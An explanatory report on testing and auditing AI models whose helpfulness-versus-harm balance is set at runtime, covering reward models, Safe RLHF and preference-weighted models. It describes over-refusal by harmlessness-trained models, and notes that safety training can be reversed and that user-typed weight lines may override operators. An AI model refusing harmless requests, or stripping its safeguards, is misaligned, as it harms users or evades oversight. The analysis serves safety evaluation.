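# Evaluating and auditing a model whose safety depends on a runtime trade-off setting

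## What a runtime trade-off setting is and what a safety test of it covers

A runtime trade-off setting controls how an AI model trades helpfulness against harm, and is chosen by a developer, operator or user after training. It may be a number between 0 and 1, or a page of written rules. The model can answer the same dangerous request differently at different settings, even though the trained model stays the same. A safety test shows how the model behaved at the settings the testers used. Extending the result to other settings requires a further argument, and sometimes there is no good one.

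### Where the trade-off comes from

A language model is first trained to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Developers turn such a model into an assistant partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert divides into three steps. First, they train the model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and train a reward model on those judgments. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model towards responses that score well.

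A reward model is a second network, usually built from a language model itself, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give the usual training rule. For a prompt p, a response y⁺ that people preferred and a response y⁻ that they rejected, training minimizes the average of

−log σ( r(p, y⁺) − r(p, y⁻) )

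where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that people prefer y⁺; a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training widens the lead of whichever response people chose. The rule takes no account of why they chose it. If some judges rewarded a useful answer and others a polite refusal, one number has to carry both.

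Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers on the helpfulness task picked the better of two responses. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one set of judgments did much worse than chance on the other, often scoring the worse response higher. Overemphasizing harmlessness produced safe answers that didn't help the person asking, and overemphasizing helpfulness produced a model that assisted with harm.

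Tanwar and Atanasova repeated the comparison with 54 small reward models. On one benchmark, those trained only on harmlessness data chose correctly on about 99% of the items where a model should refuse, but on under 6% of the items where it should answer. The second result is an extreme form of over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. Training on both kinds of data combined the two skills only partly. On average, the mixed models got right about 62% of the harmlessness items that at least one specialized model got right, and about 57% of the equivalent helpfulness items.

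Some of this is a weakness of small models, since Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models did better on both kinds of judgment at once. Some of it probably comes from the requests themselves. An explanation of how a lock fails is useful to both a locksmith and a burglar, and even a bigger network cannot identify which of them is asking from the words alone. Somebody therefore has to choose a balance. The developer can choose it during training by imposing a fixed constraint, a limit on harm that no runtime setting is meant to change, as the Safe RLHF method does. Or the developer can leave the balance open until the model is in use, which makes it a deferred trade-off.

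### The family of behaviors and the harm rate

In reinforcement learning a "policy" is a rule that gives each possible response a probability, given a prompt. Call the runtime setting w, and write π_w for the policy that the system follows at w. One trained system then holds a family of behaviors: all the policies π_w, one for each permitted value of w. The harm rate h(w) is the share of responses judged harmful on a stated set of prompts at a stated setting. In symbols,

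h(w) = E[ J(x, y) ], with x drawn from the prompt set D and y drawn from π_w( · | x),

where E means the average and J is 1 if a judge finds the response harmful and 0 if not. The formula adapts one from Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, who stress that the rate depends on the judge, the prompts, the mode in which the model runs and the way it samples its words. To estimate it, a tester takes n prompts, draws K responses to each and averages the verdicts.

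The measured harm rate depends on the judge, usually another language model, and on the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of the instructions with the same judge model. The measured harm rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing could move it by 20 percentage points. So a comparison of h at two settings means little unless the same judge scored both with the same instructions.

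With those conditions held steady, a change of setting can still move the rate. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba with a switch that makes it reason at length before it answers. They left the weights alone and turned the switch on. The share of unsafe final answers rose at every size:

| Qwen3 size (billions of parameters) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
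|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Paired tests found the difference statistically significant at the three smaller sizes. Nobody sells the switch as a safety control, and many people expected deliberation to make a model more careful. A tester who trusted that expectation would have assumed "on" was the safer setting and skipped testing it, even though it was the riskier one.

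The worst-case setting is the permitted setting with the highest harm rate, whatever its label. The harm rate is monotone if it never falls as the setting is made more permissive. If it is monotone, the most permissive setting is a worst case, though others may tie with it, and a single well-run test there gives an upper bound on the harm rate at every other permitted setting. If the harm rate is not monotone, or if nobody has checked, the worst case could be anywhere in the permitted range.

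### Four forms of the setting

The simplest runtime trade-off setting is a preference weight, which is a number, or a list of numbers summing to one, that fixes how much each objective counts. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) prints sample answers at 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, and at 0.5 each. The model refused to write a sexually explicit scene at both weightings. It also gave much the same advice on a harmless personal question, though in a more cautious tone when harmlessness was weighted at 0.8. A large change in the weights can therefore leave the substance of an answer unchanged, but a few samples can't show how often this happens. Developers can also use such weights during training, with a separate model for each weighting. The weights are a runtime setting only when one trained model accepts them as input when it is used.

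The setting can also be a written policy instead of a number. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained a model to follow an authorized customer's description of allowed and forbidden content. In one of their examples, a game studio permits graphic fights but no severed limbs. Written policies have no natural order from strict to lax, because one may be looser about violence and stricter about religion than another, so "monotone" has no meaning until someone ranks them.

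A filter threshold acts outside the model's own weights. A separate check gives each request, response or action a risk score, and the system blocks anything above a cut-off. *SciTrace* (2026), a paper on safety checks for AI agents that do scientific work, raised the cut-off from a strict 0.3 to a lenient 0.7 in four steps. The score for safe tool use fell each time, from 94.1 to 88.8 overall, while the score for the quality of the work rose from 3.63 to 3.78. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Raising the cut-off can't reduce the number of harmful responses that get through from a fixed batch, because everything that passed before still passes. But an agent's actions aren't a fixed batch, because each blocked step changes what the agent does next, so whether its safety declines steadily has to be measured.

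With an access tier, the setting depends on who the customer is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a developer may give only certain customers a system with fewer guardrails, which limits what outsiders can learn by testing the public product. Anthropic, for example, released one model under two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. A tester with access can run every tier because there are only a few, but nobody can test every possible paragraph of policy.

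### What an evaluation, a safety case and an audit must conclude

A safety evaluation measures how a system behaves under particular conditions, so its result is a harm rate for specific prompts, a specific judge and a specific setting. The evaluation should also cover usefulness because, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. They ran their models at two values of temperature, the parameter that controls how random the choice of each word is. Fine-tuned versions of a Llama model gave more harmful responses on average at the higher value, while those of a Mistral model showed no clear effect. The researchers recommend testing all the generation parameters a user can change, including some extreme combinations. If that is right for temperature, which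 nobody designed as a safety control, a setting built to alter the trade-off seems to deserve at least as much attention.

A safety case has to reach a stronger conclusion, because it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Showing that it ran the best available tests is not enough. Scope includes who can use the model and in what ways, so for an adjustable model it should name the permitted values of w. If a developer writes a case for the default setting and an operator then changes the setting,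 the case no longer applies, even though the old measurements remain correct.

In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether claims about a system are true. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to use non-public information to judge the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor who reads "harm rate below 0.2%" has to establish whether the figure is right and which settings it applies to. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include explicit conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when those conditions fail. They list drift in a system's configuration among the things to monitor. A runtime setting makes such drift easy because it is designed to be changed.

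### An example with invented numbers

Take a model with three settings, which its developer calls strict, standard and open. The figures are invented.

| Setting | Harm rate | Share of use | Harmful responses per million requests overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.1% | 90% | 900 |
| Standard | 0.3% | 9% | 270 |
| Open | 2% | 1% | 200 |

The plain average of the three rates is 0.8%. This is the expected rate for a setting picked at random, which few people need to know. The average also depends on how the developer divides the range into settings. If the developer split "strict" into two settings that behave identically, the average would drop to 0.625% even though no response had changed.

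Weighting each rate by its share of use gives an average of 0.09 + 0.027 + 0.02 = 0.137%, which is needed to estimate the total harm the service produces. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare unsafe behavior is bound to occur. At 0.137%, a billion requests would yield 1.37 million harmful responses. But the average depends on how often people use each setting. If the open setting grew to 10% of use and the strict setting's share fell by the same amount, the average would more than double, to 0.308%, with no change to the model.

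The worst case is a 2% rate of harmful responses, at the open setting. This is the relevant rate for someone seeking harm who can choose the setting, because they will choose the open one. They would need about 50 attempts on average to get a harmful response there, compared with 1,000 at the strict setting. It makes no difference to them that only 1% of ordinary use happens at the open setting. Their rate could also exceed 2%, because they choose their own prompts, which may work better than the tester's. If the developer restricted the open setting to vetted customers, and the vetting worked, the worst case for everyone else would be 0.3%.

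The choice of figure also affects how to divide trials among settings. A tester who divided 1,000 trials in proportion to each setting's use would run ten at the open setting. If the true rate of harmful responses there is 2%, the chance that ten independent trials produce none is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the test would most likely find nothing wrong at the setting where the risk is greatest.

Three questions apply to any system with a runtime trade-off setting. First, which settings does the evidence cover, and is there any reason to expect the results to hold at the others? Second, must someone test the worst-case setting, or is it enough to prove that the harm rate is monotone in the setting or to lock part of the range? Third, would a fixed constraint imposed in training have given outsiders an easier claim to verify?

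## Safe RLHF: a harm limit fixed during training

Safe RLHF is a training method in which the developer sets a limit on harm before training, and the algorithm then searches for the most helpful model within that limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Safe RLHF* and tested it on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter assistant model. The trained model has no runtime setting for trading helpfulness against harm. A tester therefore has to evaluate one policy instead of a range of policies, so if fixing a limit during training makes a system easier to verify, Safe RLHF should have that advantage.

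### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm such as financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide which mattered more. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Separate rankings seem to have made the job easier. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when giving a single overall preference.

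Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model C on the harmlessness data. A higher cost means a more harmful response. Rankings alone settle only the differences between costs, so a limit of zero would have no meaning. The safe and unsafe labels supply the missing anchor, because training also minimizes the average of

−log σ( s · C(x, y) )

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. This pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. One can then read σ(C) as the estimated probability that a response is worse than a borderline case, which is about 5% at a cost of −3. On test data, the cost models from the three rounds of training put between 84.54% and 95.62% of responses on the correct side of zero, and ranked about three pairs in four correctly.

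### The limit and its multiplier

Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and settled for a limit on the average. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later variant that uses a fixed penalty, the problem is to

maximize E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d,

where the prompts x come from the training set, the responses y come from the model, and d is the harm limit. The usual way to handle such a side condition is the Lagrangian, which turns the condition into a price:

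L(θ, λ) = E[ R(x, y) ] − λ ( E[ C(x, y) ] − d ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and λ, the multiplier, is a number that can't go below zero. The algorithm adjusts θ to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it, in alternation. When the average cost is above d, λ rises and harm counts for more in the next update. When the average cost is below d, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The update rule is

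ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ ( E[ C(x, y) ] − d ),

with α controlling the speed. In the first round λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and d was 0. An average cost of 5 would have raised λ to about 1.05, and an average cost of −5 would have lowered it to about 0.95.

The algorithm also divides each update by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harmlessness a weight of λ/(1 + λ). These sum to one, like the preference weights described earlier. At λ = 4, for example, the weights are 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness. Constrained training is therefore training with a preference weight that the algorithm keeps changing.

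### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, with a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set. In one attack, they asked for a Python program that uses a person's race to judge whether they are a good government official. The first-round model wrote the program, and the third-round model refused.

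Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the third-round model's. Human judges who compared the two models' answers also found the third-round model more helpful, and its ratings imply that it would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The evaluation set was fairly demanding because it included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. However, the model had trained on other attacks by the same researchers, so attacks by other people might succeed more often.

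The researchers also tested whether adjusting the multiplier during training worked better than fixing it. They trained models on R − νC with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. With weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, the model improved on one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. These seven values can't rule out a good fixed weight between them, and the mathematics suggests that one exists.

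### Why a limit and a weight are close

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions. The reward and cost models must be fixed and bounded. The algorithm must be free to choose any policy, with a penalty of strength β for deviating from a reference model. At least one policy must have an average cost strictly below the limit, which is known as the Slater condition. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Slater condition is usually easy to meet, because a model that refuses anything risky satisfies it.

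Under these conditions, solving the constrained problem amounts to finding the right λ. For any λ, the best policy is

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( (R(x, y) − λ C(x, y)) / β ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and π_ref is the reference model. Responses with a high reward become more likely and responses with a high cost become less likely, at an exchange rate of λ.

An invented example shows the correspondence. One prompt has two possible responses: a full answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of 4, and a refusal with a reward of 0 and a cost of −4. The reference model gives each response half the time, and β is 1. The odds of a full answer are then exp(2 − 8λ).

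| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Share of full answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| −2 | 0.39 | 25% |
| −3 | 0.49 | 12.5% |

Training with a harm limit of −2 produces the same model as training with the weight fixed at 0.39. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this equivalence. The best multiplier minimizes a convex function with an explicit formula, so the developer can compute it first and then train once with that weight fixed.

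Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the average cost never rises as λ grows. Its slope is minus the variance of the cost divided by β, and a variance can't be negative. The formula for π_λ implies the stronger result that the share of responses above any given cost never rises either, because a larger λ moves probability from higher-cost responses to lower-cost ones on every prompt. If an operator could adjust λ, raising it would therefore never increase the harm rate, provided that "harmful" meant "scored above zero by the cost model". But a human judge may disagree with the cost model. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a low score, raising λ can make that answer more common.

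In practice, a limit differs from a weight in who chooses it, when, and whether anyone can change it later. In Safe RLHF, the developer chooses d before training, the algorithm finds λ, and the finished model accepts neither number as an input. Chittepu and colleagues instead apply λ when the model is used. In the simplest version of their method, the system draws several responses from an unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest R − λC. They set λ to meet a harm budget on a small set of prompts, but whoever runs the software could change it later. Wachi and colleagues train one model for helpfulness, retrain a copy with a deliberately large λ for safety, and average the parameters of the two in proportions such as 25 to 75. Anyone who has both models can mix them again in different proportions. Other models accept the weight itself as an input, so the user can choose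 it.

### Where the correspondence fails

In the example above, a limit of −4 would require the model never to give the full answer. No policy has an average cost below −4, so the Slater condition fails and no finite multiplier can enforce the limit. Capping the multiplier causes a similar problem at less extreme limits. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a cap when it applies Dai and colleagues' objective and released cost model to a language model of only 70 million parameters. If meeting the limit requires a multiplier above the cap, the constraint becomes just a large fixed weight on cost, and the model can exceed the limit.

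Real networks also can't represent every possible policy. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, bounds the gap between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version. The bound depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate the ideal policy. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) points out that even a small gap doesn't guarantee that the resulting model meets the limit, because two models can have the same value of L when one earns more reward by doing more harm. So even if training converged on the right multiplier, an auditor still has to measure the model's harm.

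Training may not settle, because a rising multiplier makes the model more cautious, the multiplier then falls, and the model becomes less cautious again. These swings matter because the developer deploys the last version of the model, which earlier theoretical guarantees often don't cover. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a way to damp them.

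The correspondence between a limit and a weight is also likely to fail for a limit on every single response, which is the goal Dai and colleagues started with and the version most people would want. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that such strict limits don't necessarily satisfy the Slater condition.

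### Testing one fixed policy

A tester can ignore all of this theory, treat the finished model as a sealed box, and count harmful responses. Suppose the true harm rate is p. The chance that n independent tests produce no harmful response is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To support a bound of 1%, a tester needs about 300 tests with no harmful responses. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000, and a bound of 0.01% about 30,000. If one of n tests produces a harmful response, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting 0.1% would take about 4,700 tests.

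A model's true harm rate has to be well below the bound for it to pass reliably. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in 3,000 tests is only about 22%. At 0.01%, it is about 74%. Dai and colleagues' third-round model, with a harm rate of 2.45%, would fail with about 74 harmful responses in 3,000. Small test sets can't support strong claims. Wachi and colleagues measured safety on 83 hazardous prompts, and even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 3.6% on the harm rate.

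The rule assumes that the tester draws prompts at random from a stated population, so thirty rewordings of one question don't count as thirty independent tests. It also assumes that the judge recognizes harm. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses, the bound on the true rate doubles. If both assumptions hold, one run of 3,000 tests is enough for a fixed policy, but a model with ten settings would need a run at each setting or a reason to skip some.

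Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a test into the training procedure. They set some prompts aside, train on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, and then compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost over the prompts they set aside:

average cost + t · s/√m,

where m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from a standard statistical table. If the bound exceeds the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

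In one experiment they trained on 72,000 prompts, kept 4,000 for the test, and tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Their method met all five limits, but Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, so a developer who sets a limit can't assume that the trained model satisfies it. However, they ran only one trial at each limit. In a separate experiment they ran their own method 30 times, allowing it a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, and saw no failures. By the 3/n rule, 30 trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, just enough to match the chance they allowed.

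An average cost is easy to bound. If the costs had a standard deviation of 10, 4,000 responses would put the 90% confidence bound only about 0.2 above the measured average. But an average is a poor measure of rare harms, which the 3,000 clean tests are meant to check.

### How much the limit itself tells an auditor

The counting test is simple because there is only one policy to test, not because of the harm limit. It would be equally simple for a single policy trained with a fixed weight or with no regard for safety. The limit would make verification easier only if an auditor could treat it as evidence in its own right, and there are several reasons to consider it weak evidence.

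One is that the limit applies to an average. Peng and colleagues describe a model that answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, and yet one of the two answers is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation" and found signs of it in a publicly released Safe RLHF model:

| Model based on Alpaca-7B | Average cost | Outputs at or below zero cost | Outputs GPT-4 judged safe | Change in average reward |
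|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |

The cost model would give a single response with a cost of −12.5 about a one in 270,000 chance of being worse than borderline. Yet the language model with that *average* cost broke the zero limit in more than 9% of its outputs. GPT-4's safety ratings were much harsher, but they covered a partly different set of prompts, so the two safety columns aren't directly comparable. Peng and colleagues' method, which penalizes costs above zero but doesn't reward costs below it, did better on both safety measures and on helpfulness. This suggests that training against an average had sacrificed some helpfulness to make safe answers even safer.

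The cost model is another weak point because it learned from comparisons. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that a model trained on comparisons learns the order of costs better than their size, so it underestimates rare but very large harms. They tested this on simulated robots, where the true cost is known. Policies trained with a cost model of the Safe RLHF type exceeded the true limit on five of six tasks, in one case reaching a true cost of 50.78 against a limit of 40. Policies trained with the true costs also exceeded the limit on three tasks, but by less than 4%, so most of the excess probably came from the cost model. It is less clear whether language models show the same pattern, because the paper's small language-model experiment compared methods by win rate and learned cost, with no known true limit to check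 against.

The limit also covers only prompts like those used in training. A system prompt, an operator's standing instructions placed before a user's request, is part of the prompt x, so a new one makes the prompts differ from those the average was taken over. Dai and colleagues trained on single exchanges, so the limit doesn't cover long conversations either. Chittepu, Metevier and their co-authors acknowledge that their guarantee holds only while the prompts in use resemble those in training, and that users may reword requests to evade detection. The counting test is equally affected, but a tester can at least repeat the count with the new system prompt, whereas the limit is enforced only during training.

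Further training can remove the limit's effect entirely. Wachi and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, a developer can add safety to a helpful model afterwards by multiplying the probability of each response by exp(λG/β), where G is a safety score, and rescaling. The same operation with a minus sign removes the safety. They concede that others could use their idea to make models less safe, and Dai and colleagues warn that someone could use their published data to train a model with reversed objectives. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent outsiders from doing this, but not after it releases the parameters. The company's own routine updates are also further training, and even well-meant changes can lower safety, as Fraser and colleagues' work on fine-tuning illustrates. A test result for a "fixed" policy therefore applies only to the exact version of the model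 that was tested.

A fixed limit may also make a model refuse too often. Wachi and colleagues report that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers. Dai and colleagues measured a large gain in helpfulness, but the difference may come from the prompts. According to Wachi and colleagues, the original study judged helpfulness and safety on the same hazardous prompts, where evaluators tend to rate a safe answer as helpful too. They instead tested helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts, and their own models beat Safe RLHF on both measures. Peng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Average reward fell by 0.71 for the Safe RLHF model in the table and by 1.20 when they applied the method to a smaller Llama model. Average reward is an indirect measure of over-refusal, though, because it also falls when answers get worse. Because the balance is fixed in training, a security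 researcher who needs a fuller answer has no setting to change, and the developer would have to train another model.

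## Models that take a preference weight at use

Some models take the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness as an input each time they run. The usual reason for wanting this, given in *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), is that users have different needs. Children need an extremely safe assistant, whereas chemists know the hazards and mostly want helpful answers. With Safe RLHF, a developer would have to train a separate model for each group. The systems described here cover the whole range with one model, and the operator sets the balance by entering a preference weight. Below, w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w is the weight on harmlessness, so a higher w is more permissive.

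### How one model comes to serve many weights

The simplest method is to average models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one pretrained model and fine-tune a separate copy for each objective. They then multiply every parameter of each copy by that objective's weight and add the results:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Nθ_N,

where θ₁ holds the parameters of the copy trained on the first objective, and so on, and the weights sum to one. If a parameter is 0.8 in the helpful copy and 0.4 in the harmless copy, it is 0.5 at w = 0.25. The blend is a single network of ordinary size, so it costs no more to run than either copy.

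Averaging parameters doesn't average behavior, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues therefore rely on a working hypothesis. For each objective k, with score R_k,

R_k(θ(w)) ≥ w₁R_k(θ₁) + … + w_N R_k(θ_N).

The hypothesis is that a blend scores at least as well as the weighted average of its ingredients. If this held for a harmlessness score, no blend could score worse than the less safe of the two copies, so a safety tester could bound the average score of every blend from below by testing only the two extremes. But the researchers prove the hypothesis only approximately and in a simplified setting. In their language-model experiments, they tested it on tasks such as news summaries, technical questions and movie reviews, with scores for qualities like completeness and factual accuracy, but not on harm.

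Zhong and colleagues object that averaging never exposes the model to intermediate weights during training, so nothing limits how badly a blend might do there. Their own system trains on such weights directly. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to each layer. If M₀ is a layer's original matrix, the adapted one is

M = M₀ + U Σ Vᵀ,

where U and V are learned and Σ is a short list of numbers that scale the adapter's components. In Panacea, eight of those numbers are learned in the ordinary way, and the rest are the preference weights, each multiplied by a learned factor. At every training step the algorithm draws a random weighting, puts it into Σ, combines the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives in the same proportions, and updates the adapter. After training, the operator enters the desired weights in the same slots.

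Zhong and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best trade-off for "almost every" weighting, provided the adapter is flexible enough. Exceptions are possible because training maximizes an average over weightings. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows how this can lower scores in a small region of weightings. Suppose 10% of weightings are hard to serve, and a change to the model loses one point on each of these but gains one point on each of the others. The average rises by 0.8 points, so training favors the change even though it lowers the score at the hardest weighting. At w = 1, the objective also excludes harm entirely, so any remaining caution comes from the original model, a penalty for diverging from it, or behavior learned at other weights.

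Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) also train one model on many weightings in *Conditional Language Policy*. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their method as feeding the weights into the model's attention layers, the parts that relate each word to the words around it. A simpler variant puts the weights in the prompt as an extra line of text. If users can type such a line, they may be able to override the operator's choice.

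Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, build a mixture of experts from existing models that other developers fine-tuned for single objectives. They subtract the original model's parameters from each and compress the difference into an adapter, which they call an expert. They then merge these experts to make more for combinations of objectives, such as an even split. Small routers set how much of each expert to apply, based on the text the model is processing. For two objectives, the system has three experts and one router. When the operator enters a weight, the system activates the components whose weights are nearest to it.

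This design complicates testing because the routers respond to the text, so the same w can produce different mixtures on different prompts. The set of active components also changes as w moves along its range, so a tester would want measurements on both sides of each change.

The strongest recent results are in Karouzos and Aletras (2026), *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, also has one adapter per objective, but trains the adapters together instead of combining them afterwards. With two objectives, each layer's matrix is

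M(w) = M₀ + c ( w·B₁A₁ + (1 − w)·B₂A₂ ),

where B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ are the two adapters and c is a constant. During training, one weight does two jobs: it mixes the adapters that write the responses, and it sets how much each objective counts when the algorithm scores them. Both jobs turned out to matter. On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing w moved the average harmlessness score by up to 1.98 points. When the researchers trained with either the mixture or the scoring held at an even split, the movement shrank to less than 0.2.

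LambdaMix needed one training run and 32,000 sampled responses, compared with five runs and 160,000 responses for a set of five single-weight models. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, it also beat all ten single-weight models that Karouzos and Aletras trained using the same Qwen model, on both measures. However, testing it takes more work because there are many policies to examine.

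### How researchers score a range of settings

Evaluators usually generate responses at a grid of weights, score them with reward models, and average the scores at each weight. Karouzos and Aletras used weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with one response to each of 1,354 test prompts, and scored the responses with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. Li and colleagues describe steps of 0.1 or 0.05 for two objectives and list 13 weightings for three. They also relied mainly on reward models, but used GPT-4 to compare some responses with the original model's. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) follows the same approach with two open-source reward models.

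The number of weightings to test grows quickly with the number of objectives. Zhong and colleagues tested 11 weightings for two objectives, in steps of 0.1. With steps of 0.2, they needed 21 for three objectives, 56 for four and 126 for five. For ten objectives, they needed 715 even with steps of 0.25, and steps of 0.1 would have required 92,378. The grids they used are manageable only when each setting needs a few hundred responses. If each setting needed the 3,000 clean tests that support a harm rate below 0.1%, 715 settings would take more than two million tests.

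The choice of points matters too. The 13 weightings that Li and colleagues list include all three extremes but none that divides the weight between just two objectives. For an assistant scored on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, that leaves out every setting where harmlessness has zero weight and the other two share it all. (A separate comparison on two other datasets did pair humor with helpfulness.) *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses 31 weightings, including the extremes and points along the edges between them. It tests the extremes to check that the model excels at a single objective when a user asks for only that one. A safety tester would test the same points to see how much harm the model does when nothing in the weighting discourages it.

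Researchers summarize the results with a Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse. To compare two fronts, they often compute the hypervolume of each. For two objectives, this is an area, measured from a chosen reference point, that covers every pair of scores that at least one tested setting equals or beats on both objectives.

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and the reference point is (0, 0). Setting A scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, so it covers an area of 0.54. Setting B scores 0.9 and 0.5, so it covers 0.45. The two areas overlap by 0.30, so the hypervolume is 0.54 + 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.69. Adding setting C, which scores 1.0 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for harmlessness, raises the hypervolume to 0.70. Adding a setting can never lower the hypervolume, however dangerous the setting is. A setting D with scores of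 0.5 and 0.2 would leave it unchanged, because A and B both beat D on each objective. D would also not appear on the front, although a user could still select it.

Hypervolume is reasonable for comparing training methods, where a bad setting does no harm if nobody uses it. It is misleading for safety, because a person seeking harm would look for exactly the settings that it rewards or ignores. Readers also can't compare the figures across papers, because each result depends on the scale and reference point that the researchers chose. Karouzos and Aletras report 0.87 for LambdaMix on the 9-billion-parameter model against 0.78 for its best rival, while Zhong and colleagues report 915 for one Panacea model against 517 for averaging. Rame and colleagues measure the area on the other side of the curve, so a lower number is better.

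### Whether more weight on harmlessness makes a model safer

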